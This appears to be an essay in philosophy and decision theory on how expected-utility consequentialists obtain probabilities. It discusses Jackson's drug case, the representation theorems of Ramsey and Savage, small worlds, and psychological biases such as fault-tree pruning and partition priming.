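# Estimating probabilities in expected-utility consequentialism

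## What expected-utility consequentialism asks an agent to estimate

Consequentialism is a family of moral theories on which the goodness of results settles what people ought to do, but it leaves open what goodness is. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the classical utilitarians, identified the good with happiness. Later consequentialists have preferred the satisfaction of desires, or a longer list that includes friendship, creativity and art. David Cummiskey explains in *Consequentialism* (International Encyclopedia of Ethics, 2020) that a consequentialist can accept any of these accounts and add only that morality should promote whatever is good in itself. Most consequentialists apply this to single acts, holding that an act is right if no alternative open to the agent has better results.

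People rarely know what results an act will have. Consequentialists therefore borrow from decision theory, the general study of rational choice, and assign probabilities to the possible results.

### The formula

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* presents expected utility theory as the orthodox account of choice under uncertainty. Take one option, *a*, and list its possible outcomes, O₁ to Oₙ. An outcome is a complete way things might turn out if the agent does *a*, as far as it matters to the choice. Each outcome has a utility, U(O), which is a number for how good it is, and a probability, P(O | *a*), which is how likely it is given that the agent does *a*. The expected utility of the option is then

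EU(*a*) = P(O₁ | *a*) × U(O₁) + P(O₂ | *a*) × U(O₂) + … + P(Oₙ | *a*) × U(Oₙ)

and an agent ought to choose an option for which this sum is highest.

The name "expected utility" misleads people. Feldman (2006) warns in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* that an act's expected utility is not the amount of good that anyone expects it to produce. For example, a gamble with even odds of +100 and −100 has an expected utility of 0, although neither outcome has a utility of 0.

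The expected-utility calculation has four inputs: the options, their outcomes, the probabilities and the utilities. The rest is multiplication and addition. Only the differences between utilities matter, so adding 50 to every utility in a problem changes no choice. Utility also need not rise in proportion to welfare. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a utilitarian who thinks the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare could still give an outcome with twice the welfare less than twice the utility. She would then be cautious about risk. Some decision theorists derive the probabilities from an agent's preferences, but an agent who intends to work through the formula needs them before she starts.

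### Jackson's three drugs

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the standard example in 1991. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts numbers on the case, treating the partial cure from drug A as certain for simplicity:

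| Option | Possible outcomes | Probability | Utility | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | partial cure | 1 | +90 | 90 |
| Drug B | complete cure, or death | 0.5 each | +100, or −100 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0 |
| Drug C | complete cure, or death | 0.5 each | +100, or −100 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0 |

Jill ought to prescribe drug A, which is also what nearly everyone thinks before seeing any arithmetic.

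Jackson built the case as a counterexample to the rule that an uncertain agent should do whatever is most likely to be the best thing. Jill is certain that either B or C would do John more good than drug A. A therefore has no chance of being best, and following the rule would mean choosing B or C, with a 50% chance of killing him. The rule goes wrong because it considers only how likely each option is to be best, and ignores how bad the option could be otherwise. A complete cure is worth 10 units of utility more than a partial cure, while death is worth 190 less. Jill would therefore have to be more than 95% sure that B was the cure before B became the better choice (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90). In Feldman's version the safe drug is worth 75 instead of 90, which lowers the required confidence to 87.5%, still far above Jill's 50%.

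An agent who is uncertain about outcomes can still have a clear choice. Jill does not know which drug is the cure, but she can decide because the story includes the probabilities. These can be rough, since drug A remains the best choice as long as the probability that B is the cure is between 5% and 95%.

Other choices are much more sensitive to the exact probabilities. Feldman discusses an example from a textbook by Mark Timmons, in which someone must decide whether to hold a charity event indoors or outdoors. On the natural reading of the figures, the outdoor event is worth 2,000 on a dry day and −80 on a wet one, and the indoor event is worth 400 whatever the weather. With a 20% probability of dry weather, the outdoor event has an expected utility of 0.2 × 2,000 + 0.8 × (−80) = 336, so the organiser should hold it indoors. At 25%, the outdoor figure is 440 and she should hold it outdoors.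 An organiser who knew only that rain was "more likely than not" could not tell which to choose.

### Credence, evidence and chance

The 0.5 in Jackson's case could be any of three kinds of probability. It could be Jill's *credence*, her degree of belief that B is the cure. It could be the *evidential probability*, how probable that claim is given her evidence, whatever she believes. Or it could be an *objective chance*, a feature of the world that would exist even if nobody had beliefs or evidence. Card and Smith (2020) adopt this last reading in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, where they state the formula with the "true probability (according to the universe)" that an act will have given consequences. An agent can make a different kind of mistake about each of the three.

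Suppose the formula uses Jill's credences. She can hardly misjudge a credence, since 0.5 is the correct figure if that is how confident she is. But her credences can be incoherent, as when she gives 0.5 to B being the cure and 0.6 to C, knowing that exactly one of them is. She may also have no credence to report. Feldman imagines asking a doctor about some elaborate outcome she has never considered, and thinks an honest doctor would answer that she has no particular view. More seriously, a credence can be coherent and foolish. If Jill skips the medical literature and feels 99% sure on a hunch that drug B is the cure, B has an expected utility of 98 given that credence, and on the credence reading she ought to prescribe it.

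Under evidential probability, Jill's hunch is a mistake, because her evidence gives B no better than even odds, and she ought to prescribe A. She can be wrong about how far her evidence supports a claim, but the outcome does not reveal this kind of error. If B later turns out to have been the cure, 0.5 was still the right probability for someone who knew only what Jill knew. The drawback is that an agent may be unable to work out the probability. Feldman accepts that such probabilities exist, as objective facts about how a body of evidence bears on an outcome, but denies that any real person in an interesting situation could work out what they are.

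If the probabilities are objective chances, an agent who misestimates them is wrong about the world, and can be wrong even after interpreting the evidence perfectly. This view has an awkward result in Jackson's case. Which drug kills is already a fact about the drugs and John's body. If that fact determines what will happen, the chance that drug B cures him is either 1 or 0, not 0.5. The drug that cures him then has an expected utility of 100, which is higher than drug A's, so Jill again has advice she cannot follow, because she does not know which drug that is.

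Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies, whose 1992 paper Feldman examines in an appendix, hold that agents should nonetheless aim at the option that is best by the objective chances. For an agent who does not know the chances, they propose averaging the possible values of each chance, weighted by the agent's credence in each value. Jill gives half her credence to "the chance that B cures is 1" and half to "the chance that B cures is 0". The average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so drug A is again the better option. The proposal works, but only by using Jill's credences. Objective chance may belong in an account of what would be ideal, but an agent still needs probabilities of her own.

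### Actual and expected results

Some consequentialists define right and wrong without using probability. They hold that an act is right if its results are in fact at least as good as those of any alternative, a view called *actual-consequence* consequentialism. *Expected-consequence* consequentialists hold instead that an act is right if its expected utility is at least as high as that of any alternative. Cummiskey's entry gives the example of a passer-by who pulls an infant from a pond, where the infant grows up to be another Hitler. The rescue was right judged by its expected results but wrong judged by its actual results, though nobody could blame the rescuer. Cummiskey thinks it plainly counterintuitive to call the rescue wrong, and reports that most consequentialists judge acts from the agent's point of view.

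Jackson's own argument concerned guidance more than blame. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Heydari Fard's *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem* (2018), that a guide to action must in some suitable sense be "present to the agent's mind". The fact that drug B would cure John is not present to Jill's mind, so it cannot guide her. The rival view's label "actual" is also slightly misleading. Hajek observes in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that an agent performs only one of her options, so only that one has any consequences. Comparing it with the others means asking what they would have led to, which nobody can observe.

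Part of the dispute may be over the meaning of "ought". Philosophers who think the word has several legitimate senses can say without contradiction that Jill objectively ought to prescribe the cure and that, given her evidence, she ought to prescribe drug A. Those who think it has a single sense have to choose between the two claims.

Judging acts by their expected rather than actual results narrows the gap between what is right and what an agent can know, but does not close it. An agent can still choose or miss the act with the highest expected utility by luck, just as she can with the best actual result. Feldman describes a drunken doctor who botches his calculations, gives up and hands over the first bottle in the drawer, which happens to be the treatment with the highest expected utility on his evidence. He also describes a careful doctor who checks every sum twice but prescribes the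 wrong treatment because a burst of solar radiation has made his calculator malfunction. The drunken doctor deserves the blame, even though he performed the act with the highest expected utility and the careful doctor did not.

Feldman goes much further, arguing that an agent needs more knowledge to work out an act's expected utility than its actual utility. To work out the actual utility, she must know what the act's consequences will be and how good they are. To work out the expected utility, she must know *every possible* outcome and the value and probability of each. So if ignorance was the reason for giving up on actual utility, he argues, switching to expected utility does not solve the problem.

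This is right about exact totals and, I would have to be shown, about little else.

To choose between options, an agent only has to compare them. Jill can see that drug A has the highest expected utility without listing every way John's life might go, but she can't work out which drug has the highest actual utility, however long she thinks about it. Feldman himself allows that calculation makes sense in some medical cases, where the options are few and a doctor can look up success rates and side effects, but he thinks such cases are rare.

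### A criterion of rightness and a decision procedure

A *criterion of rightness* states what makes an act right, while a *decision procedure* is the steps an agent follows to reach a choice. R. Eugene Bales distinguished the two in *Act-utilitarianism* (1971), which most later writers cite.

Bales was answering critics who held that nobody could live by act-utilitarianism, the version of act consequentialism that utilitarians defend. One practical objection was that anyone who stops to compare the merits of saving and not saving a drowning man has in effect decided not to save him. One logical objection was that an agent choosing between acts A and B must calculate, but calculating is itself an act, C, which she could choose not to do. She must therefore weigh A, B and C, but that weighing is another act, D, and so on without end.

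Bales did not deny the difficulties, but replied that they count against a method of choosing, not against an account of what makes acts right. The right acts could be exactly those with the best results even if trying to compare results were a hopeless way to find them. Similarly, "Buy the shares that will rise the most" correctly describes the best portfolio but does not help an investor choose it. Bales confined his defence to theories of actual consequences and did not claim that act-utilitarianism was true. He also conceded that utilitarians had encouraged the confusion between rightness and method, since J. J. C. Smart, one of the best known, had offered the theory as a method for deciding what to do.

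The distinction between a criterion of right action and a decision procedure is independent of the one between actual and expected results, and philosophers have combined them in different ways. Timmons, as Feldman reads him, takes actual results as the criterion and uses expected utility to guide choice. Jackson makes expected utility the criterion but does not commit himself to any particular mental process; he thinks a person sometimes ought to act without deliberating at all. The principle "maximise expected utility" does not itself spell out a procedure, so Feldman had to write one. The agent lists her alternatives, then lists every possible outcome of the first, with the value of each outcome and its probability on her evidence. She multiplies each value by its probability and adds up the products. She does the same for every other alternative, then performs the act with the highest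 total. A consequentialist who finds this absurd as a daily routine can follow rules or habits instead, and keep the formula as the standard those rules have to meet.

The effect of a missing probability depends on the role expected utility plays. An agent following Feldman's procedure cannot complete it without the probability. If expected utility is the criterion of rightness, the problem can be more serious, because where the evidence fixes no probability, there may be no fact about which act has the highest expected utility, and so no fact about which act is right. An actual-consequence criterion still determines which act is right, but an agent who accepts it has to choose without probabilities to guide her. Jackson stipulates Jill's probabilities in his example, which leaves open where real agents get theirs and what follows for consequentialism if they cannot get them.

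## Whether probabilities must come before preferences

Feldman's procedure starts with probabilities and ends with a preference for one act over the others. Some decision theorists, called constructivists, think this order is wrong and that an agent starts with preferences between acts. If those preferences fit together in certain ways, there is a probability function and a utility function on which she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Decision theorists call a proof of this a *representation theorem*. Constructivists treat the probabilities as a description of the agent's preferences, so on their view anyone who complains that she cannot find the probabilities before she chooses has misread the theory.

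Savage gave the approach its best-known form in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). Other writers had tried to extend logic by measuring how strongly one proposition supports another. Savage thought this roundabout and began with decisions, because he held that people ultimately want a way to choose between courses of action.

### Reading a probability off a choice

Offer someone two tickets. One pays £100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. The other is a lottery ticket with a 30% chance of paying £100. Suppose she doesn't mind which she gets. If she chooses by expected utility, the two tickets must have the same expected utility, so, writing *p* for her credence in rain,

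*p* × U(£100) + (1 − *p*) × U(nothing) = 0.3 × U(£100) + 0.7 × U(nothing)

If she prefers £100 to nothing, only *p* = 0.3 makes the two sides equal. An interviewer can find this number without her naming it, by starting with a lottery she would turn down and improving the odds until she wavers. The method needs only the agent's choices, so it also applies to firms and language models.

However, this method takes the lottery's 30% probability as given. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), Frank Ramsey showed how to avoid assuming a probability at the start.

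### Ramsey's method

Ramsey distrusted introspection as a measure of belief because people often have no feeling about the things they are surest of. He thought the strength of a belief lay in how far a person would act on it. But choices depend on desires as well as beliefs. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley 2004) reconstructs the four steps Ramsey took to separate the two.

1. Find a proposition that the agent cares nothing about in itself and thinks as likely to be true as false. Ramsey called propositions of the don't-care kind *ethically neutral*. A coin toss will usually serve. Suppose the agent prefers sun to snow, but is indifferent between "sun if heads, snow if tails" and "snow if heads, sun if tails". Her credence in heads must be 0.5, since any other figure would make one of the two offers better.
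2. Use the coin to compare differences in value. If she prefers "A if heads, D if tails" to "B if heads, C if tails", then A and D together are worth more to her than B and C together. The gap between A and B is therefore larger than the gap between C and D.
3. Build a scale. Give a ticket to an indoor concert the value 1 and no ticket the value 0. Anything she likes exactly as much as a coin toss between them gets 0.5, anything she likes as much as a toss between that and nothing gets 0.25, and so on until the scale is fine enough.
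4. Measure her credence in anything else. Suppose a book token comes out at 0.3 on the scale, and she would as soon have the token as a promise of the concert ticket if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. Her credence in rain is the value of the token minus the value of the worse prize, divided by the difference between the two prizes: (0.3 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.3.

Ramsey also listed axioms that an agent's preferences must satisfy for the method to work. For example, she must be able to compare any two prospects, and for any two there must be a third whose value lies halfway between them. He only sketched the proof of his theorem. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott describes the theorem as somewhat incomplete and offers a new one that avoids ethically neutral propositions.

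### Savage's theorem

Savage describes a choice with *states*, *consequences* and *acts*. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and an event, such as rain tomorrow, is a set of states. An act assigns a consequence to every state: carrying an umbrella leads to one consequence if it rains and another if it doesn't. The agent has preferences between acts, and Savage imposes axioms on them, which in rough terms are these:

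- She can rank any two acts, and her rankings are transitive.
- If two acts have the same consequences whenever it stays dry, her preference between them does not depend on what those shared consequences are. Savage called this the *sure-thing principle*.
- If she prefers one consequence to another, she prefers it whichever event occurs.
- Whether she would rather bet on rain or on a home win does not depend on the size of the prize.
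- She is not indifferent between everything.
- If she prefers one act to another, then for any consequence she can divide the states into a finite number of events, so finely that substituting that consequence in any one of them, in either act, would not change her preference.

None of these mentions probability. Savage defines it through bets. Rain is more probable than a home win, for a given agent, if she would rather receive a prize if it rains than receive the same prize if the home team wins. The axioms ensure that this ranking has the properties a probability ranking should have. Comparisons with finely divided events then turn the ranking into numbers. Suppose she finds all 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses equally good to bet on. If she would rather bet on rain than on a set of 307 sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 308 than on rain, her credence in rain lies between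 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.300. More tosses would narrow the range. Once each consequence of an act has a probability, the act amounts to a lottery, so Savage could obtain utilities by a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already worked out for lotteries.

In *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, Gaifman and Liu summarise Savage's result as showing that any preferences satisfying his postulates determine a probability distribution over the states and an assignment of utilities to the consequences. Savage offered the postulates as standards for an idealised rational person, and asked his readers to consider how they would react if they caught themselves violating one. He did not think the postulates would lead reasonable people to the same probabilities, even on the same evidence.

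### An agent who has not made up her mind

Jill, the physician in Jackson's example, wants to know which drug to prefer. If she already prefers drug A, she can prescribe it without any numbers. If she has no preference yet, a constructivist has nothing from which to derive her probabilities. Even if she later prescribes drug A, we can infer only that her credence that drug B is the cure is between 5% and 95%.

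Ramsey supports the constructivist less than he seems to. Bradley stresses that Ramsey's method presupposes an agent who already has degrees of belief and chooses by expected benefit, and that Ramsey was asking how to measure those beliefs. On this reading, the agent has the beliefs before anyone measures them, just as a patient has a temperature before a nurse takes it.

The constructivist's best reply is that Jill doesn't need to start with a preference between the drugs, only with preferences between simpler things. She may easily see that she would be equally happy to win £100 if B is the cure or £100 if a coin lands heads. That gives her a credence of 0.5, which she can use in choosing what to prescribe. This works, and it is a sensible way for people to find out what they think. But the constructivist has then given up the claim that preferences come first, because Jill has a probability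 before she has a preference between the drugs. She also had to think about the medical literature to compare the bets, so comparing them was a way of estimating the probability.

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, accepts that people have to construct both their preferences and their probabilities. He argues that Savage's case for the axioms relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. He treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, in which the agent compares her problem to a game of chance. The analogy is close for Jill, who has no reason to favour B over C. In other problems it may be poor, and the agent has no theorem for determining when it is.

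A constructivist could also drop preferences and apply the axioms directly to what an agent ought to do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. Sometimes this settles a choice without probabilities. If an organiser ought to hire a caterer if it rains, and ought to hire the same caterer if it doesn't, then the organiser ought to hire the caterer. Most choices can't be settled this way. The encyclopedia's version of the theorem derives utilities but takes probabilities as given, since one of its axioms makes the permissibility of an option depend only on its possible outcomes and their probabilities.

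### Comparing every pair of acts

Savage's first axiom assumes that the agent has already compared every pair of acts. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) doubt that rationality always requires this. They imagine a lecture called "Cydophines and Abordites". Someone who has no idea whether these words name enzymes, grammatical structures or algebraic groups has no view on whether all cydophines are abordites. She could assign the claim a probability of 72.3% and stay coherent, but they think it would be irrational to pick a number arbitrarily and insist that it was the probability.

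Even a familiar subject can involve far more comparisons than anyone has made. Suppose an agent may bet on black or red from either of two urns, which gives her four bets to compare. A state specifies the colour drawn from each urn, so there are four states. Savage counts every way of assigning a win or a loss to those states as an act, which makes 2⁴ = 16 acts. The extra twelve include a bet that pays only if the two colours differ, which nobody has offered her. With ten urns, she would have 20 bets available and 2¹⁰²⁴ conceivable acts, a number with 309 digits.

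Consequentialists cannot easily keep the number of states small, because each state has to specify what every option would lead to. As Gilboa and his co-authors point out, a president who goes to war can therefore never find out which state was the true one. They think it may be reasonable to require complete preferences over a few states that arise naturally in the problem, but that this requirement is much more demanding when a theorist has constructed the states to cover everything.

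A constructivist can answer that people have to act whether or not they feel ready. In another case from the same paper, a health official must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard immunisation of newborn babies. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and may cause others, and nobody knows the exact probabilities. The official will either add it or not, and the constructivist can say that her decision shows which she prefers. Gilboa and colleagues concede that people do reach decisions, and that a theory with gaps in the preferences doesn't fully explain those decisions. But the official may have followed her profession's default or tossed a coin, rather than acted on a preference. And a probability inferred from a decision cannot be a reason for it. If a government goes to war and then infers from having done so that it must have thought the enemy 90% likely to have nuclear weapons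 soon, it has not justified the war.

A better reply is to treat completeness as something to work towards. The agent starts with the comparisons she is confident about and uses the other axioms to extend them, which can settle many further cases. But if two rankings remain open, each may come with its own probabilities, and choosing between the rankings then means choosing between the probabilities. If she doesn't choose, her preferences support a set of probability functions rather than a single one. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that coherence and justification can conflict, and that some situations may have no perfectly rational choice.

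### When the value of a prize depends on the state

Suppose a farmer can rank every act and satisfies all of Savage's axioms. She is indifferent between £100 if the coming season is wet and £100 if it is dry, and an interviewer concludes that her credence in each is 0.5. But in a dry season her crops fail, and money may then matter more to her. Put the utility of no payment at 0, and two quite different accounts fit her choices:

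| Account of the farmer | Credence: wet, dry | Utility of £100: wet, dry | Credence × utility: wet, dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money matters equally in both seasons | 0.5, 0.5 | 8, 8 | 4, 4 |
| Money matters four times as much in a dry season | 0.8, 0.2 | 5, 20 | 4, 4 |

The lower row is the upper row with every utility in the wet state multiplied by 0.625 and every utility in the dry state multiplied by 2.5. Since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 and 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, every act keeps the same expected utility, so no choice between acts could show which account is true.

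Savage's axioms rule out a farmer whose preference between two consequences reverses between wet and dry seasons, but they allow one for whom the difference in utility between any two consequences is larger in a dry season. His theorem gives her a unique probability of 0.5 for a wet season only because it assumes that a consequence has the same utility in every state. If she actually thinks a wet season is 80% likely, that probability is not her credence.

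Both accounts recommend the same acts for the farmer's own choices, so a constructivist may reply that this is harmless. But the accounts can recommend different acts when someone combines her probability with other utilities. For example, a water board might be choosing between flood banks, worth 10 in a wet season and nothing in a dry one, and a reservoir, worth 20 in a dry season and nothing in a wet one. The reservoir has the higher expected utility, 10 to 5, if the probabilities of a wet and a dry season are (0.5, 0.5), but the flood banks do, 8 to 4, if they are (0.8, 0.2).

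Ramsey's approach suggests a stronger reply: adjust the prizes until they are equally good in both states. His proof needed prospects of equal value with and without the event, and Bradley secures them by assuming that for any two propositions, some addition to the first makes it as good as the second. A dry season with enough compensation would then be as good to the farmer as a wet season with £100, and bets with prizes matched like this would reveal her credence of 0.8. But nobody can give her a choice of seasons, so an observer has to rely on what she says she would prefer, which is weaker evidence than watching her bet.

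Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, instead let utility vary with the event. Many probability functions then fit the same preferences, and they give an economic reason for selecting one. A consequentialist can select one using her moral theory if it already specifies how good each outcome is. If £100 is worth 5 in a wet season and 20 in a dry one, she can solve *p* × 5 = (1 − *p*) × 20 to get a probability of 0.8 for a wet season. In both cases, preferences alone no longer determine the probabilities. The ambiguity is greater if the agent's preferences are also incomplete. *Shape of Incomplete Preferences* shows that such preferences yield a set of probabilities, each paired with utilities that vary by state.

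### When the estimate has to come first

A bookmaker whose bets already cohere does not need to estimate probabilities first, and neither does an economist who only wants to describe what consumers choose. The vaccine official does, because her preference between the two policies is supposed to be the conclusion of her reasoning, and she must explain to the parents how she reached it. She may arrive at her probabilities by imagining bets, but she needs at least a rough range before she can prefer one policy for its expected results. The water board is in the same position even if its members have firm preferences, because it takes its probabilities from one source and its utilities from another.

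Consequentialists who define right acts by evidential probability need more than any representation theorem can supply. Someone who gives zero probability to the claim that smoking is dangerous will still give it zero after reading every study, and Gilboa and colleagues note that she violates none of Savage's axioms. A constructivist could infer her credence perfectly from her choices and still learn nothing about what the evidence supports. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2012) add in a later paper, *Rationality of belief*, that when the states cover everything that might matter, the Bayesian approach cannot describe how an agent forms her first probabilities. She has to get them some other way, and before that she has to decide what the possible states and outcomes are, since real problems do not come with a list of them, as Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009) observe in *Constructive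 Decision Theory*.

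## Listing the outcomes and giving them first probabilities

Jill has to consider only two outcomes for drug B, cure and death. A physician with a real patient could add an allergic reaction or a cure followed by a relapse, and divide each of those by how long John lives and whom he meets. Card and Smith stress that act consequentialists have to count all of an act's consequences, so that each decision is a branching point for the universe. Nobody can list all those branches, so an agent has to group them, and how she groups them affects the probabilities she arrives at.

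### Small worlds

When people make a decision, they isolate a problem and ignore most of the rest of the world. Savage called the isolated problem a *small world*. Each of its states combines a great many states of the full, or "grand", world. He likened this approach to the proverb "cross that bridge when you come to it" and contrasted it with "look before you leap", which taken literally means surveying every possible state of the world and then choosing a single plan for one's whole life. He thought it ridiculous to follow the second proverb literally, because nobody could come close to doing it.

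The consequences in a small world also group together many possible outcomes. In Savage's example, a man is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his money. How much he will enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm and whether illness in the family leaves him short of cash. Owning it is therefore a gamble, and if he treats it as a definite pleasure, he has already averaged over the possibilities in his head.

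That average depends on probabilities the agent may not notice. The organiser of the charity event valued a wet outdoor event at −80, but wet days include both drizzle and thunderstorms. Suppose the event is worth 20 in drizzle and −980 in a storm, and one wet day in ten is stormy. The average is then 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−980) = −80, as she assumed. In a week when a wet day is as likely to bring a storm as drizzle, the average falls to −480. With a 25% chance of a dry day, the outdoor event is then worth 0.25 × 2,000 + 0.75 × (−480) = 140, less than the 400 she can get indoors. If she still uses −80 for a wet day, she will calculate 440 and hold the event outdoors.

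Savage saw that an agent's preferences in a small world could also satisfy all his axioms and still yield the wrong probability for an event, one that differs from her probability in the grand world. The farmer seemed to give a wet season a probability of 0.5, when her real credence was 0.8, because her small world contained the consequence "£100" but left out whether her crops had failed.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) advise an agent to distinguish possibilities in at least as much detail as her purposes require. This is sensible, but she often can't tell whether a detail matters until she has estimated how likely it is and how much difference it would make. Savage admitted that he had no general rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

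### When branches are missing

Engineers often list outcomes with a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when part of a tree is missing. They asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to estimate how many delays each cause accounted for. One group saw six named causes and a category for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six causes removed. The researchers warned every group that the named causes probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

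If the students had allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved the whole share of the deleted causes into "all other problems". The same researchers give the results in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980):

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Starter, ignition and mischief removed (29 students) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
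| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "All other" if students had allowed for the missing causes | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. Those who saw the tree without the starter, ignition and mischief branches gave "all other problems" 21.5%, compared with the 44.1% implied by the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share into "all other", while students who saw the same tree moved 16%. The comparison is rough, with only 13 and 16 mechanics in the two groups, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found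 that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still failed to adjust completely.

Leaving out a branch can lower people's estimate of the total risk as well as distort the share they assign to each branch. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start, for any reason, than people who saw the full tree. In the 1978 experiments, people also judged a branch more important when it was split in two.

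Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people give "all other problems" so little probability. People may fail to think of causes that aren't in front of them. They may be unsure where a cause belongs and file it under a branch they can see. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes. That trust would make a low figure for "all other problems" reasonable, but an agent who drew up her own list can't justify a low figure this way.

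### When the categories change

Even a complete list of outcomes can bias the probabilities people assign. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that these probabilities lean towards an equal share for each category listed. They suggest that a typical assessor starts with equal shares, which they call an *ignorance prior*, and adjusts too little for what she knows.

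In a 2003 article, Fox and Rottenstreich produced a similar effect with wording alone. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the article's studies with 603 Americans. Some participants estimated the probability that next Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the week, a wording that suggests two possibilities. Others estimated the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The median answers were about 24% and 15%, though both wordings describe the same event. When participants were asked about the hottest day falling on a weekday, the pattern reversed, as the theory predicts. The two-way wording produced an answer of 60%, and the seven-way wording produced 71%, or five days in seven.

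The effect also appeared when people had relevant information. Participants read that a company would make offers to 10 of 100 applicants, and that one applicant's referee called her bright and hard-working but somewhat set in her ways. The median probability that she would get an offer was 70% with the two-way wording and 50% with the other. The effect did not clearly replicate for a question about a share price, and the wording did not reliably change whether people chose to gamble on that share. The evidence that wording affects stated probabilities is therefore stronger than the evidence that it affects choices.

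*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a weighted average of the probability a person's knowledge supports and an equal share for each category. Suppose a planner's knowledge supports a 10% probability of a flood, but she puts a quarter of the weight on equal shares. If her categories are "flood" and "no flood", her answer is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. If flood is one of five kinds of season, her answer is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.125. If a flood bank is worth building only when the probability is above 15%, she would build it using the two categories but not using the five.

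She can reduce the damage by estimating with more than one set of categories and asking why the answers differ. She will need to do this most on subjects she knows least about. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* presents a psychological model in which equal shares have more influence when people know less, and reports that this matches the experimental results.

### Possibilities nobody has in mind

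*Unawareness* is failing to think of a possibility at all, as opposed to giving it a low probability such as 1%. Slovic and colleagues mention the pesticide DDT, which farmers were using widely before scientists had considered its side effects. Weighing the known outcomes carefully could not have given those side effects the right probability.

An agent can allow for outcomes she hasn't thought of by adding "something else" to the list. She then needs a probability for a category she can't describe. She also needs a utility for it, which may be harder to assign, because the category could include outcomes as different as a cure for malaria and the collapse of a fishery.

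An agent also has to decide what to do with her old probabilities when a new possibility occurs to her. Some economists and philosophers have proposed keeping the ratios between the old probabilities fixed. Suppose a shopkeeper finds money missing from the till and thinks it 80% likely that her assistant stole it and 20% likely that she miscounted. Then a friend asks whether her husband might have taken it to the bank. If she gives this a probability of 50%, the rule lowers the probability of theft to 40% and of miscounting to 10%, so theft is still four times as likely as miscounting.

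Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that this is not a general requirement of rationality. The shopkeeper's opinion of her assistant's honesty shows why the rule is hard to state. Before her friend spoke, she thought he was four times as likely to be dishonest as honest. Now she thinks he is 60% likely to be honest, because both the miscount and the trip to the bank are explanations in which he is honest. If she had kept the four-to-one ratio fixed, she would still be 80% sure that he was a thief. A defender could restrict the rule to the explanations she had originally listed, but would then have to say which of her old opinions count as old explanations. Steele and Stefánsson think the boundary between old and new commitments is too blurred for a general rule.

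de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the orthodox Bayesian approach, on which an agent has one probability function covering everything and updates it on evidence. She thinks philosophers have been wrong to reject it for relying on catch-all categories. On her view, an agent whose awareness grows becomes able to tell apart possibilities that she previously ran together. The shopkeeper's husband was in "something else" all along, and she has now picked him out. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it makes the original probability of "something else" very important. If she had given it 1%, merely dividing it cannot make the trip to the bank more than 1% likely.

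Agents can do a little better than guess. An agent can't foresee what will surprise her, but Steele and Stefánsson point out that people learn to recognise the situations in which surprises are likely. Suppose 3 of the last 20 new pesticides did harm of a kind nobody had tested for. A regulator might then start with 15% for "something else". She expects nationwide use of the next pesticide to be worth 50 and a regional trial 35 if there are no surprises, and guesses that a surprise would cost 200 nationwide and 20 in the trial:

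- Nationwide: 0.85 × 50 + 0.15 × (−200) = 12.5
- Regional trial: 0.85 × 35 + 0.15 × (−20) = 26.75

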